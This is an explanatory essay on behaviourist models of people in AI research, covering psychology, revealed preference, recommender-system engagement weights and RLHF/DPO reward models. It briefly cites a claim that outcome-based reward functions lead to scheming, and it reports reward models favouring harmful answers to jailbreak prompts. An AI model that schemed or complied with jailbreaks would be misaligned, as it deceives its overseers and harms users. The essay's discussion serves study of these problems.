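# Behaviourist Models of People in AI Research and the Human Values They Leave Out

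## What it means to model a person by behaviour alone

A behaviourist model represents a person only by what they do, or would do, in given circumstances. Much of the work in artificial intelligence (AI) relies on such models. Recommender systems, which select videos, posts or products for each user, work mainly from what users click on and how long they watch. Reward models, which developers train on human judgements and then use to score a chatbot's outputs, often work only from people's choices of the better of two answers. Economists who study AI usually describe workers and consumers by the choices they would make at given wages and prices. All these models leave out anything about a person, including their values, that does not show in their behaviour.

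Critics of behaviourist models, many from philosophy and the humanities, object that people value things for reasons, which a list of choices omits. Defenders reply that choices are what a researcher can observe. The debate began before computing, among psychologists in 1913 and economists in 1938. AI researchers later adopted much of the economists' vocabulary.

### Behaviourism in psychology

At the start of the twentieth century, many psychologists studied consciousness through introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own mental states. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, attacked both the subject and the method. He wanted psychology to be "a purely objective experimental branch of natural science" that aimed to predict and control behaviour. Much of his complaint concerned replication. Watson wrote that when a psychologist failed to reproduce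 an introspective finding, colleagues blamed the psychologist's untrained introspection, whereas chemists would suspect the apparatus or the reagents. No experiment could settle such disputes, and psychologists disagreed even about how many colour sensations there are.

Watson proposed to drop words like "mind" and "consciousness" and look for regularities between stimulus and response, so that a researcher who knew one could predict the other. His example was his own fieldwork on birds at Tortugas. He watched what the birds did, reared their young to separate habit from heredity, and found that he could partly control the adults' reactions by using the nest and egg as stimuli. He said he would study an educated European in the same general way, though this would take several lifetimes.

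The behaviourist B. F. Skinner made a sharper objection to mental explanations in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950). He argued that someone who explains an animal's action by its expectation of food must then explain the expectation, which is at least as hard, and will probably stop looking for the conditions in the animal's surroundings that would account for the action.

Skinner treated preference as a measurable pattern of behaviour, without referring to liking. He gave pigeons two keys to peck and varied which pecks brought food. We would ordinarily say that a bird pecks one key more because it prefers that key. Skinner instead expressed the preference as the relative rates of pecking at the two keys, and traced it to the bird's tendency to switch from one to the other. One bird showed a preference of about three to one. When he stopped the food, its pecking died away over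 seven daily one-hour sessions, but the ratio between the keys held steady, so preference measured this way had regularities of its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes three kinds of behaviourism. The first is a rule that psychologists should study behaviour and leave mental states alone. The second is a research programme that explains behaviour by stimuli, responses and histories of reward. The third is a theory about the meaning of words, on which saying that someone believes it is raining just describes what they would do in various situations. A psychologist could follow the rule without accepting the theory.

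Psychology largely abandoned behaviourism as cognitive science matured from about 1960, and much of the influential criticism came from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner had argued that a viewer who says "Dutch" in front of a painting is responding to subtle properties of the picture. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) pointed out that the viewer might as easily have said that the picture clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or brought back last summer's camping trip. Skinner could explain each remark only by naming some further property as the stimulus, and he could name it only after the viewer had spoken. The explanation therefore predicts nothing, and the "stimulus" is now something in the viewer's mind rather than in the picture.

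Chomsky agreed that, without independent findings about the nervous system, a record of inputs and responses is the only evidence available. But he rejected Skinner's assumption that the speaker contributes almost nothing between input and response.

Young children produce sentences they have never heard, which a history of rewards does not readily explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no amount of reward for pointing at ice cream will affect someone who does not see that the thing in front of them is ice cream. Translating mental words into behavioural ones also tends to be circular. For example, arriving at the dentist's at two o'clock is a sign that someone believes they have an appointment then only if they want to keep it, and "want" is another mental word.

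None of this amounted to a single decisive refutation of behaviourism, and its methods survive in behaviour therapy and in laboratory work on animal learning. The line between behaviourists and cognitive psychologists was also never quite clear. Edward Tolman wrote of "purpose" and "expectation" while working as a behaviourist, and later cognitive psychologists claimed him as a forerunner. *Ambivalent Tolman* finds this reading anachronistic but partly invited by his own prose. *The Search for Cognitive Terminology* quotes the American Psychological Association's present definition of psychology as "the study of mind and behavior".

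### Preference and utility in economics

Economists kept the behaviourist view for longer. It is still the orthodoxy in some parts of the discipline, according to Dietrich and List (2016) in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Its history in economics starts with the utility function, which gives higher numbers to preferred options. In the 1930s, economists widely thought that utility could not be measured, and many had already replaced it with preferences, which only rank the options. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* how Paul Samuelson tried in 1938 to rid economics of both utility and preferences. He wanted to derive everything that the theory of preference implied about consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone.

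Suppose Ana eats lunch at a canteen that rarely offers all its dishes at once. On Monday she chooses soup over salad, on Tuesday salad over pie, and on Wednesday soup over pie. Her choices imply a ranking with soup first, salad second and pie last. A utility function can represent this ranking with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally well with 50, 10 and 9, since only the order matters. We can also use the ranking to predict that she will take soup if offered all three dishes, a menu she has not yet faced.

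On Thursday the kitchen offers all three, and Ana takes the salad, although on Monday she chose soup when salad was available. Unless she is indifferent between them, no assignment of numbers to the dishes fits both choices. Her choices violate Samuelson's condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that someone who picks one option when another is available never pick the second when the first is available.

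The weak axiom was not enough to recover the whole theory, as a change to the example shows. If we leave out Thursday and suppose that Ana took pie over soup on Wednesday, she has chosen soup over salad, salad over pie, and pie over soup. No two of these choices contradict each other, but together they form a circle, so no ranking fits all three. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a restriction that excludes such circles. With it, as Beck explains, the theory built on choices and the theory built on utility have the same implications for demand. If a shopper's purchases satisfy the restrictions, some utility function exists that would have produced them.

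Houthakker had proved that a utility function exists without giving a way to compute one from a real, finite set of purchases. Sydney Afriat supplied that in 1967. Suppose that in week $i$ the prices are $p_i$ and a shopper buys the quantities $x_i$. Afriat's test looks for a utility number $u_i$ and a positive weight $\lambda_i$ for every week, such that for each pair of weeks $i$ and $j$

$$u_i - u_j \le \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j).$$

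The product on the right, leaving aside the weight, is the extra amount that week $i$'s basket would have cost at week $j$'s prices. If it is negative, the shopper in week $j$ passed over a cheaper basket, so the basket they bought must have the higher utility. Suppose bread costs 1 and milk 2 in week one, and the prices swap in week two. The shopper buys one loaf and four pints in week one, then four loaves and one pint in week two. Each basket costs 9 when bought, and each week the other basket would have cost only 6. The inequalities then require $u_1$ to be below $u_2$ and $u_2$ to be below $u_1$, which no numbers can satisfy. If the shopper had bought the same baskets in the opposite weeks, each would have cost 6 and the alternative 9, and suitable numbers would be easy to find. From such numbers a researcher can build a utility function that fits every purchase.

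Samuelson's programme initially tried to do without utility, but it ended up producing tools for calculating it. Economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to forecast choices in new settings, just as the earlier example used Monday to Wednesday to forecast Thursday.

### What the canteen records leave open

Ana's ranking of soup above salad is a *revealed preference*, meaning one that someone infers from her choices alone. If she tells the cook that she would rather eat salad, she reports a *stated preference*. When the two conflict, it is not obvious which to believe, because people misreport their preferences and also eat things they wish they had not.

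A *policy* is a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Ana's policy is the list of what she takes from each menu. A policy requires less consistency than a utility function. Thursday's choice of salad contradicts the ranking of dishes, but it fits into a policy because the menu of three dishes is a separate situation with its own entry, "salad". Software that predicts a user's next click from what is on the screen estimates a policy, and it can do so without ranking anything.

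Thursday's choice need not have been a lapse, either. Dietrich and List discuss a case from the economist Amartya Sen, about a dinner guest who at home would always take the larger apple. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, but the guest is being sensible, because it is impolite to take the biggest apple on the plate. A *thin description* of what the guest values records only a ranking or a score. A *thick description* includes the meaning of the value, the reasons for it and its social setting, in this case a table where taking the biggest apple is greedy.

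An observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether the guest follows a norm of politeness, wants the host's approval, or has elaborate preferences over apples-in-company. Dietrich and List hold that one of these explanations may still be true, and that a researcher could look for it by asking the guest or watching other dinners. They defend a form of *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind that cause behaviour. They compare these states to electrons, which physicists also know only by their effects.

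### Three questions to ask of any model

"Behaviourist" can describe a model's data, its theory of preference or the use that people make of it, and these can come apart. (The word has yet another use: Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, applies it to reward functions, the rules that score an AI system during training, when they depend only on the system's outward conduct and its results, which is a different matter from how to represent a person.)

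A model may admit only behaviour as evidence, which for Ana would mean only canteen records. Speech is harder to classify, since talking is also behaviour. Skinner's school was willing to use people's reports about their own minds as data, whereas the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics", would test theories against choices alone. The useful distinction is between treating a report as one more response to predict and treating it as testimony, which may be true or false of the speaker.

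If the model's "preferences" only summarise behaviour, "Ana prefers soup to salad" means that Ana takes soup when she could have salad. For a mentalist, the same sentence refers to something in Ana that leads her to take the soup. Someone can hold the summary view about economics only. Beck imagines an economist who holds it telling a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, and meaning what any other diner would mean.

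One question is whether to judge a system built on the model only by the behaviour it produces. If the canteen plans its menus from Ana's and her colleagues' records, the manager can measure success by counting the meals sold, or by finding out whether the diners are healthier and are glad, on reflection, of what they ate.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. An economist may have only purchase data and still regard preferences as states of mind. Dietrich and List think the phrase "revealed preference" suggests this view, since behaviour that reveals something is evidence of something other than behaviour. A marketing department might collect questionnaires and brain scans and still use "preference" to mean only a pattern in what customers buy. A canteen manager might believe that diners have real tastes, interview them at length about them,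 and then keep whichever menu sells best.

The same numbers in a computer can usually be read as summaries of behaviour or as estimates of a state of mind, so an engineer may never have to choose between the two. The choice becomes pressing when someone uses the numbers to draw conclusions about what people value. The questions about evidence and success affect the engineering directly, and problems with each need different fixes. Interviews would give the canteen manager better evidence about the diners, but they would not change the menu as long as sales remained the only test of it.

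## How recommender systems represent their users

A video platform has millions of users whom its employees will never meet, so its engineers need a numerical representation of each one. In the 1990s, recommender systems usually represented a user as a set of ratings. By the mid-2010s, they mainly used a record of clicks and viewing time. Several of the largest platforms now use a long sequence of the user's actions, which a model learns to continue.

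### Ratings to predict

The first recommender systems helped people find things in growing catalogues of messages, films and music. Many worked by *collaborative filtering*, which predicts how a person will rate an item from other people's ratings. Suppose Ben and Carla have rated the same twenty films and mostly agreed. If Carla then gives five stars to a film Ben has not seen, the system predicts that he would rate it highly too. It needs no information about the film, or about why either of them liked the earlier films.

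Later systems replaced the search for similar people with a calculation. Each user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $p_u$, each film $f$ gets a list $q_f$ of the same length, and the predicted rating is

$$\hat r_{uf} = \mu + b_u + b_f + p_u \cdot q_f.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ corrects for how generously this user rates, and $b_f$ corrects for how highly people in general rate the film. The last term is large when the user's numbers match the film's. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. One number might track a taste for slow films, but nobody specifies that taste in advance, and many of the numbers have no obvious meaning.

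In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, released about 100 million ratings and offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict a hidden set of ratings with 10 per cent less error than its own software. Netflix measured error as root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If a system predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars and the user gives 5, 3 and 4, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the RMSE is about 1.29 stars. Because of the squaring, the two-star miss counts four times as much as the one-star miss. The team that won in 2009 had reduced the error from about 0.95 stars to about 0.86.

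A star rating is a stated preference, but the contest used it only as a number to predict. Ratings put films in order, as Ana's choices did with her lunches, but RMSE also treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) revives this complaint, which the researcher Xavier Amatriain made in 2011.

### From accuracy to retention

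Netflix never used the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize. The anthropologist Seaver (2018) reports in *Captivating algorithms* that Netflix's engineers found it unwieldy and costly to run. The company had also begun streaming films and now wanted subscribers to keep watching.

Seaver did fieldwork with developers of music recommenders in the United States between 2011 and 2016, when the field was losing faith in root-mean-square error (RMSE). At a 2014 conference, he watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with an enormous "RMSE" crossed out. Improvements had become hard to find, and a graduate student told Seaver that preferences were simply "noisy". Experiments supported the student's view. People often gave the same item different ratings on different occasions, which limits how accurately any system can predict them. Other researchers asked users how satisfied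 they were and found that, beyond a certain point, lower RMSE was not associated with greater satisfaction.

Developers replaced RMSE with measures drawn from usage logs rather than surveys, although part of the evidence against RMSE had come from asking users. Streaming services record every pause, skip and repeat, and developers began to treat these records as ratings that users gave without noticing. They also used the logs to measure satisfaction by retention, reasoning that people who keep using a service must like it. Netflix engineers wrote in 2012 that they now focused on members' enjoyment, which they measured by hours watched and by how long people kept their subscriptions. Seaver adds that equating satisfaction with retention eased a conflict inside the companies, because many developers wanted to help users while their business colleagues wanted to capture them.

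One of his informants, whom he calls Mike, was chief scientist of a personalised radio service. Mike said he was responsible for making the music "awesome", and said of new listeners, "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked."

Some of this language came from behaviourist psychology. Nir Eyal's book *Hooked* (2014) taught companies to build habits in their users, and B. J. Fogg's laboratory at Stanford, whose alumni include Eyal and a co-founder of Instagram, studied how software could change people's behaviour. But Seaver does not think Mike was citing Eyal. He describes a looser common sense in the industry, influenced by behaviourism but not faithful to it. The clearest influence he finds is the belief that logs are more reliable than ratings because users produce them unwittingly.

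The developers also broke Watson's main rule by talking constantly about satisfaction and enjoyment, the sort of mental words he wanted psychologists to drop. They treated behaviour as a sign of a state of mind, then worked to increase the behaviour. Seaver's fieldwork is good evidence of how such people talked and what they measured, but it cannot show how common the attitude was outside the companies he visited.

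### Clicks and watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described a large system of this kind. One neural network cut millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and a second ranked them. To represent a user, the first network turned each recently watched video into a list of numbers and averaged the lists. It did the same with recent searches, and added a few facts such as age, gender and location.

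YouTube had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but its engineers trained the first network on what people watched and counted a completed video as a success. They explained that they had orders of magnitude more data on watching than on ratings, which let them recommend obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated.

For the ranking network they had to decide which behaviour to predict. A system that ranks by the chance of a click favours misleading titles, so they ranked by expected watch time. Their method was a modified logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In training, each click counted in proportion to the minutes of viewing that followed, and each ignored recommendation counted once. If YouTube shows a video $N$ times, and $k$ people click and watch for $T_1, \dots, T_k$ minutes, the model learns the odds

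$$\frac{T_1 + \dots + T_k}{N - k},$$

which come close to the average minutes per showing as long as few people click. Suppose YouTube shows a video with a sensational thumbnail 1,000 times, and 200 people click but leave after half a minute. The odds are 100/800, or 0.125. A plainer video gets 100 clicks from 1,000 showings, and each viewer stays for five minutes, so its odds are 500/900, or about 0.56. Ranking by clicks would put the sensational video first, while ranking by watch time puts the plainer one well ahead.

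Watch time corrects a fault in clicks, but it is still only a measure of behaviour. It cannot distinguish an evening of viewing that someone enjoyed from one they wish they had spent sleeping.

Engineers have reasons besides the volume of data for relying on behaviour. Logs are easy to collect, since people create them just by using the service, and they arrive fast enough for a company to test a change every week or even every day. Surveys interrupt people, most of whom do not answer, and the experiments on repeated ratings suggest that the answers would be inconsistent anyway. These are good reasons for using logs, but they do not show that logs accurately reflect what people want. Said and colleagues complain that in much of the field "behavior is treated as truth".

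Logs contain reactions only to items that the user came across, often because an earlier version of the system displayed them, and more data of the same kind would not fix this weakness. Statistical methods can adjust for what that version displayed most, but Said and colleagues point out that these methods still cannot correctly assess a recommendation of something good that the user never saw.

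### A sequence to continue

Averaging a user's history throws away its order. Someone who moved from beginners' guitar lessons to advanced ones looks the same as someone who gave up on the advanced lessons and went back. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta kept the order by treating a user's history much as a language model treats text. They represented it as a sequence of alternating items and actions: a video, "watched to the end", another video, "skipped". To evaluate a new video, the system adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts the user's next action.

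The Meta team dropped many of the summary statistics that engineers had built by hand, such as counts of past clicks, because a model could work them out from the chain. Their largest model had 1.5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). In live tests it raised the main measure of engagement (recorded actions on a platform, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits) by 12.4 per cent. Quality also kept improving in a regular way as the team used more computation for training, as it does with language models.

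Other companies have followed. OneRec (2025), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, generates a whole list of videos for a session instead of scoring candidates one by one. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X, formerly Twitter, announced in January 2026 that its feed used a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) adapted from the language model Grok-1. In the notes to a later release, *X algorithm*, xAI states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and relies on the user's engagement history.

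This kind of model represents the user as a policy, where each situation is the history so far plus a new item. It could learn Ana's habit of having salad on Thursdays as easily as any other pattern.

Said and colleagues accept that order matters, but they object to training a model only to predict the next click. Someone might sit through six months of poor guitar tutorials before finding a good teacher. A model that predicted this person's path perfectly would recommend the poor tutorials first.

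### Turning predictions into a feed

Predictions alone do not order a feed, because a user may be likely to "like" one post and to reply to another. Platforms therefore give each action a weight, multiply it by the predicted probability of that action, add up the results and sort the posts by their totals:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid \text{user, post}).$$

Twitter published its weights in 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted and incomplete. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* explains that the main code contained only placeholders of zero and that the real values were in a separate repository. The table below applies six of the weights, as listed by the software vendor PostEverywhere, to two imaginary posts. One is a photograph of a heron that people like, and the other is a remark about cyclists that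 people argue about in the replies. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight (2023) | Heron: probability | Heron: points | Cyclists: probability | Cyclists: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 1% | 0.750 |
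| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Total** | | | **0.172** | | **0.866** |

The remark about cyclists scores five times as high as the heron post, although readers are a fifth as likely to like it and ten times as likely to give it negative feedback. The heron post would score higher only if the chance of negative feedback on the remark reached about 1.4 per cent. A reply earns the same points whether the reader is delighted or furious.

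404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on an August 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X's feed put engagement above all else. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that predicting replies had contributed most to "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. He said that the company had since multiplied the reply prediction by fifteen for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen sharply. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) says its reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed.

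### X's code in late 2026

On 13 August 2026 X released a much fuller version of its code, including the weights then in use. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that a like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5. The largest reward, 20, was for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere. Choosing "Not interested" counted −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and filing a report −234.

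Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so a small weight on reports would have had no effect.

The August weights reverse the ranking of the two imaginary posts. If we keep the same probabilities, treat negative feedback as "not interested" and leave out the author's responses, for which Antipov gives no weight, the heron post scores about 0.07 and the remark about cyclists about −0.04. But quoting a post earned 5 points, so a 3 per cent chance that the reader would quote the remark to denounce it would be enough to rank it first again.

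X also adjusts the totals. According to Antipov, it multiplies them by 0.75 for posts from accounts the reader does not follow, applies a growing penalty to repeated posts by one author, and separates similar posts in a final step. The company is therefore willing to give up some predicted engagement for variety.

X has kept changing the weights. Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its notes, predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their ranking. The public code omits one switch, so Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, though he thinks it probably is. In October, Elon Musk, X's owner, announced work on better predicting viewing time and which posts people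 read to the end. The effect on feeds remains unclear, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

Published weights show what the company rewards, but little about how the model arrives at its probabilities. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann observes that earlier code openly favoured Musk's own posts. A trained transformer could have a similar bias in its learned parameters, where nobody could find it by reading the code.

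### Surveys, buttons and controls

Platforms know that engagement can mislead them, and they have added ways for users to object. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow described one in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never see or answer such a survey, so the company trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would answer. It tests the model on answers it left out of the training.

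YouTube's user surveys bring back the star rating as a check on watch time, along with the old difficulties about noisy answers. They give YouTube evidence that is missing from its logs. But most users' answers are predicted from their behaviour, and the prediction will be wrong for anyone who judges a video differently from people who behave similarly.

A "not interested" button lets users object without waiting for a survey. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* (2023) welcomed the heavy weight Twitter gave to negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort, though it described clearer controls as far better. Such buttons do not always do what their labels suggest. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) compared YouTube users who pressed various buttons with a control group. Pressing "not interested" prevented only about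 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" about 43 per cent.

X's formula suggests one reason why such a button can disappoint. A user presses it to tell the company something, but the ranking model treats the press as one more action to predict, so its effect depends on how much it changes the model's estimates for later posts. Blocking an account or muting a word works as a command, because X removes the matching posts before it ranks anything, regardless of predicted engagement.

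### Evidence, preference and success

Recommender systems use some evidence besides unprompted behaviour. Star ratings and survey answers are both reports from users, but companies use them differently. YouTube does not count minutes watched if the viewer rates them poorly, which treats the rating as testimony about whether the time was well spent. The Netflix contest treated ratings only as responses to predict.

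It is harder to say what counts as a preference in these systems. A 4 per cent chance of a reply is a forecast of behaviour, whatever state of mind would lead to the reply. The developers Seaver studied talked in mentalist terms, treating continued listening as a sign of liking, but they supplied that inference themselves. X's total score is a poor candidate for the reader's utility function because it combines the reader's predicted actions with weights the company chooses. When X raised the penalty on "not interested" between August and December, the order of posts in a reader's feed could change even if nothing about the reader had changed.

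Companies rely most heavily on behaviour when they judge whether a recommender system is successful. Mike boasted that his company had measured how every change to the service affected listening and retention. YouTube's engineers tuned their ranking through live tests, and the Meta team reported its gains in engagement. Surveys can change such a system only if the company is willing to reject a version that keeps people watching longer but leaves them less satisfied. Retention figures would not reveal that dissatisfaction, and they can rise whether a system serves its users' tastes or changes them.

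## How reward models turn human judgements into scores

Recommender systems learn mostly from unprompted behaviour, whereas chatbot developers more often ask people for judgements. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers take a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers and use it to write pairs of answers to the same request. People hired as *annotators* pick the better answer in each pair. The developers then train a reward model to give the picked answers higher scores, and adjust the language model until its own answers score highly.

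### From choices to numbers

An annotator's pick establishes only that one answer beat another. To turn picks into scores, researchers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is *noisily rational choice*. On this assumption people tend to pick the option they value more, but they sometimes slip, and they slip less often when the difference is large. If the reward $r(c)$ is a number for how much someone values option $c$, the probability that they choose it is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

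$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistent the person's choices are. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best option. Psychologists and economists have used this choice rule since the late 1950s, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

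If soup, salad and pie have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1, the rule predicts that Ana, offered all three, will choose soup 67 per cent of the time, salad 24 per cent and pie 9 per cent. Thursday's salad, which no ranking could fit, is now one of the less likely outcomes. The sizes of the rewards also matter under this rule. Rewards of 50, 10 and 9 give the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1, but would have Ana choosing soup practically every day. If the rule is true of her, a researcher who knows how often she chooses each dish can therefore work out how far apart the rewards are.

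Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the rule to many kinds of feedback besides comparisons, treating each as a choice from a set of options the person may never be shown. Someone who demonstrates a route to a robot has chosen it over all the other routes they could have demonstrated. The value of $\beta$ matters when researchers combine several kinds of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's consistency is particularly harmful, because their mistakes are then treated as evidence of what they want. With comparisons alone, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so most researchers fix it at 1. In general, researchers cannot use people's choices to separate how rational they are from what they value.

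With only two options, A and B, the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

When the two rewards are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73 per cent when A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent when it is higher by 3.

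The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training program calculates a loss, a penalty for poor prediction:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and adding 100 to the score of every answer to a request would not change the loss. Researchers still use this loss, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives it in the same form.

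### From scores to a chatbot

The chatbot is a policy in the sense introduced earlier, since it assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$ to a request $x$. Developers want to raise the average score of its answers, but they do not trust the reward model everywhere. It learned from answers that the starting model wrote, and may be badly wrong about text of a very different kind. They therefore subtract a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. The policy that strikes the best balance is

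$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The target policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. In practice, developers approximate this policy by trial and error, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that requires a lot of computation and is often unstable.

Rafailov and colleagues saw that they could run the equation backwards. Any trained policy implies a reward for each answer, namely $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the request. That quantity cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so they could put the policy straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

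$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. The implied gap between their scores is $0.5 \times \ln 4$, or 0.69, which predicts that annotators choose A two times out of three. If they choose it more often than that, further training will raise A's probability again.

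This method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat the older procedure at summarising text and at answering single requests. But it still assumes, as the older procedure does, that an annotator has a hidden reward for every answer and chooses noisily according to it.

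### A mild majority and a strong minority

That picture causes problems when annotators disagree. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a note to a colleague whose father has died. Answer A says that the father is in a better place now. Answer B offers sympathy and some help with the colleague's work. Of a hundred annotators, 55 choose A because they find it slightly warmer. The other 45 choose B, and strongly prefer it, because they think A presumes a faith the colleague may not share.

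If $g$ is the gap $r_A - r_B$, the average loss is

$$-0.55 \log \sigma(g) - 0.45 \log\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.55$. The fitted gap is therefore $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20 in favour of A. It would be the same 0.20 if the 55 had felt strongly and the 45 had hardly cared. If we count a mild preference as 1 point and a strong one as 10, B is better on average by $0.45 \times 10 - 0.55 \times 1$, or 3.95 points. (This sum takes for granted that one person's points are comparable with another's, which many economists have denied.)

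The next stage of training can turn a narrow majority preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. If the starting model was equally likely to write either note and $\tau$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2.0}$, about 7.4, and the finished chatbot writes A 88 per cent of the time. The data don't include the minority's reason or how strongly they held it, so an objection to presuming someone's faith looks the same as a dislike of the phrasing.

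Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of such cases. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they were following or what mood they were in. They prove that, when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the learned scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

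With two answers, the Borda count amounts to majority rule. With more, adding an answer that nobody ranks first can reverse the order of two others' scores, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Suppose people also rank a curt note, C, and all of them put it below B. The 55 rank it last, while the 45 still prefer it to A. A now wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 72.5 per cent, so the reward model scores B highest.

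The extra note happened to help the minority here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where a minority is badly harmed. A company trains a chatbot to advise American school students on university admissions. Most of its customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users have slightly less to read, but a few may lose their chance to afford college.

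The learned order does match the order of average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer. That is plausible for slips of attention, but not for income or religion. The researchers prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from such comparisons. This is a failure of *identification*, meaning that even unlimited data could not single out one order.

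Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges cut that to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This caution is sensible when disagreement is a sign of danger, but the same method would probably favour the blandest of several condolence notes.

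### How much people care

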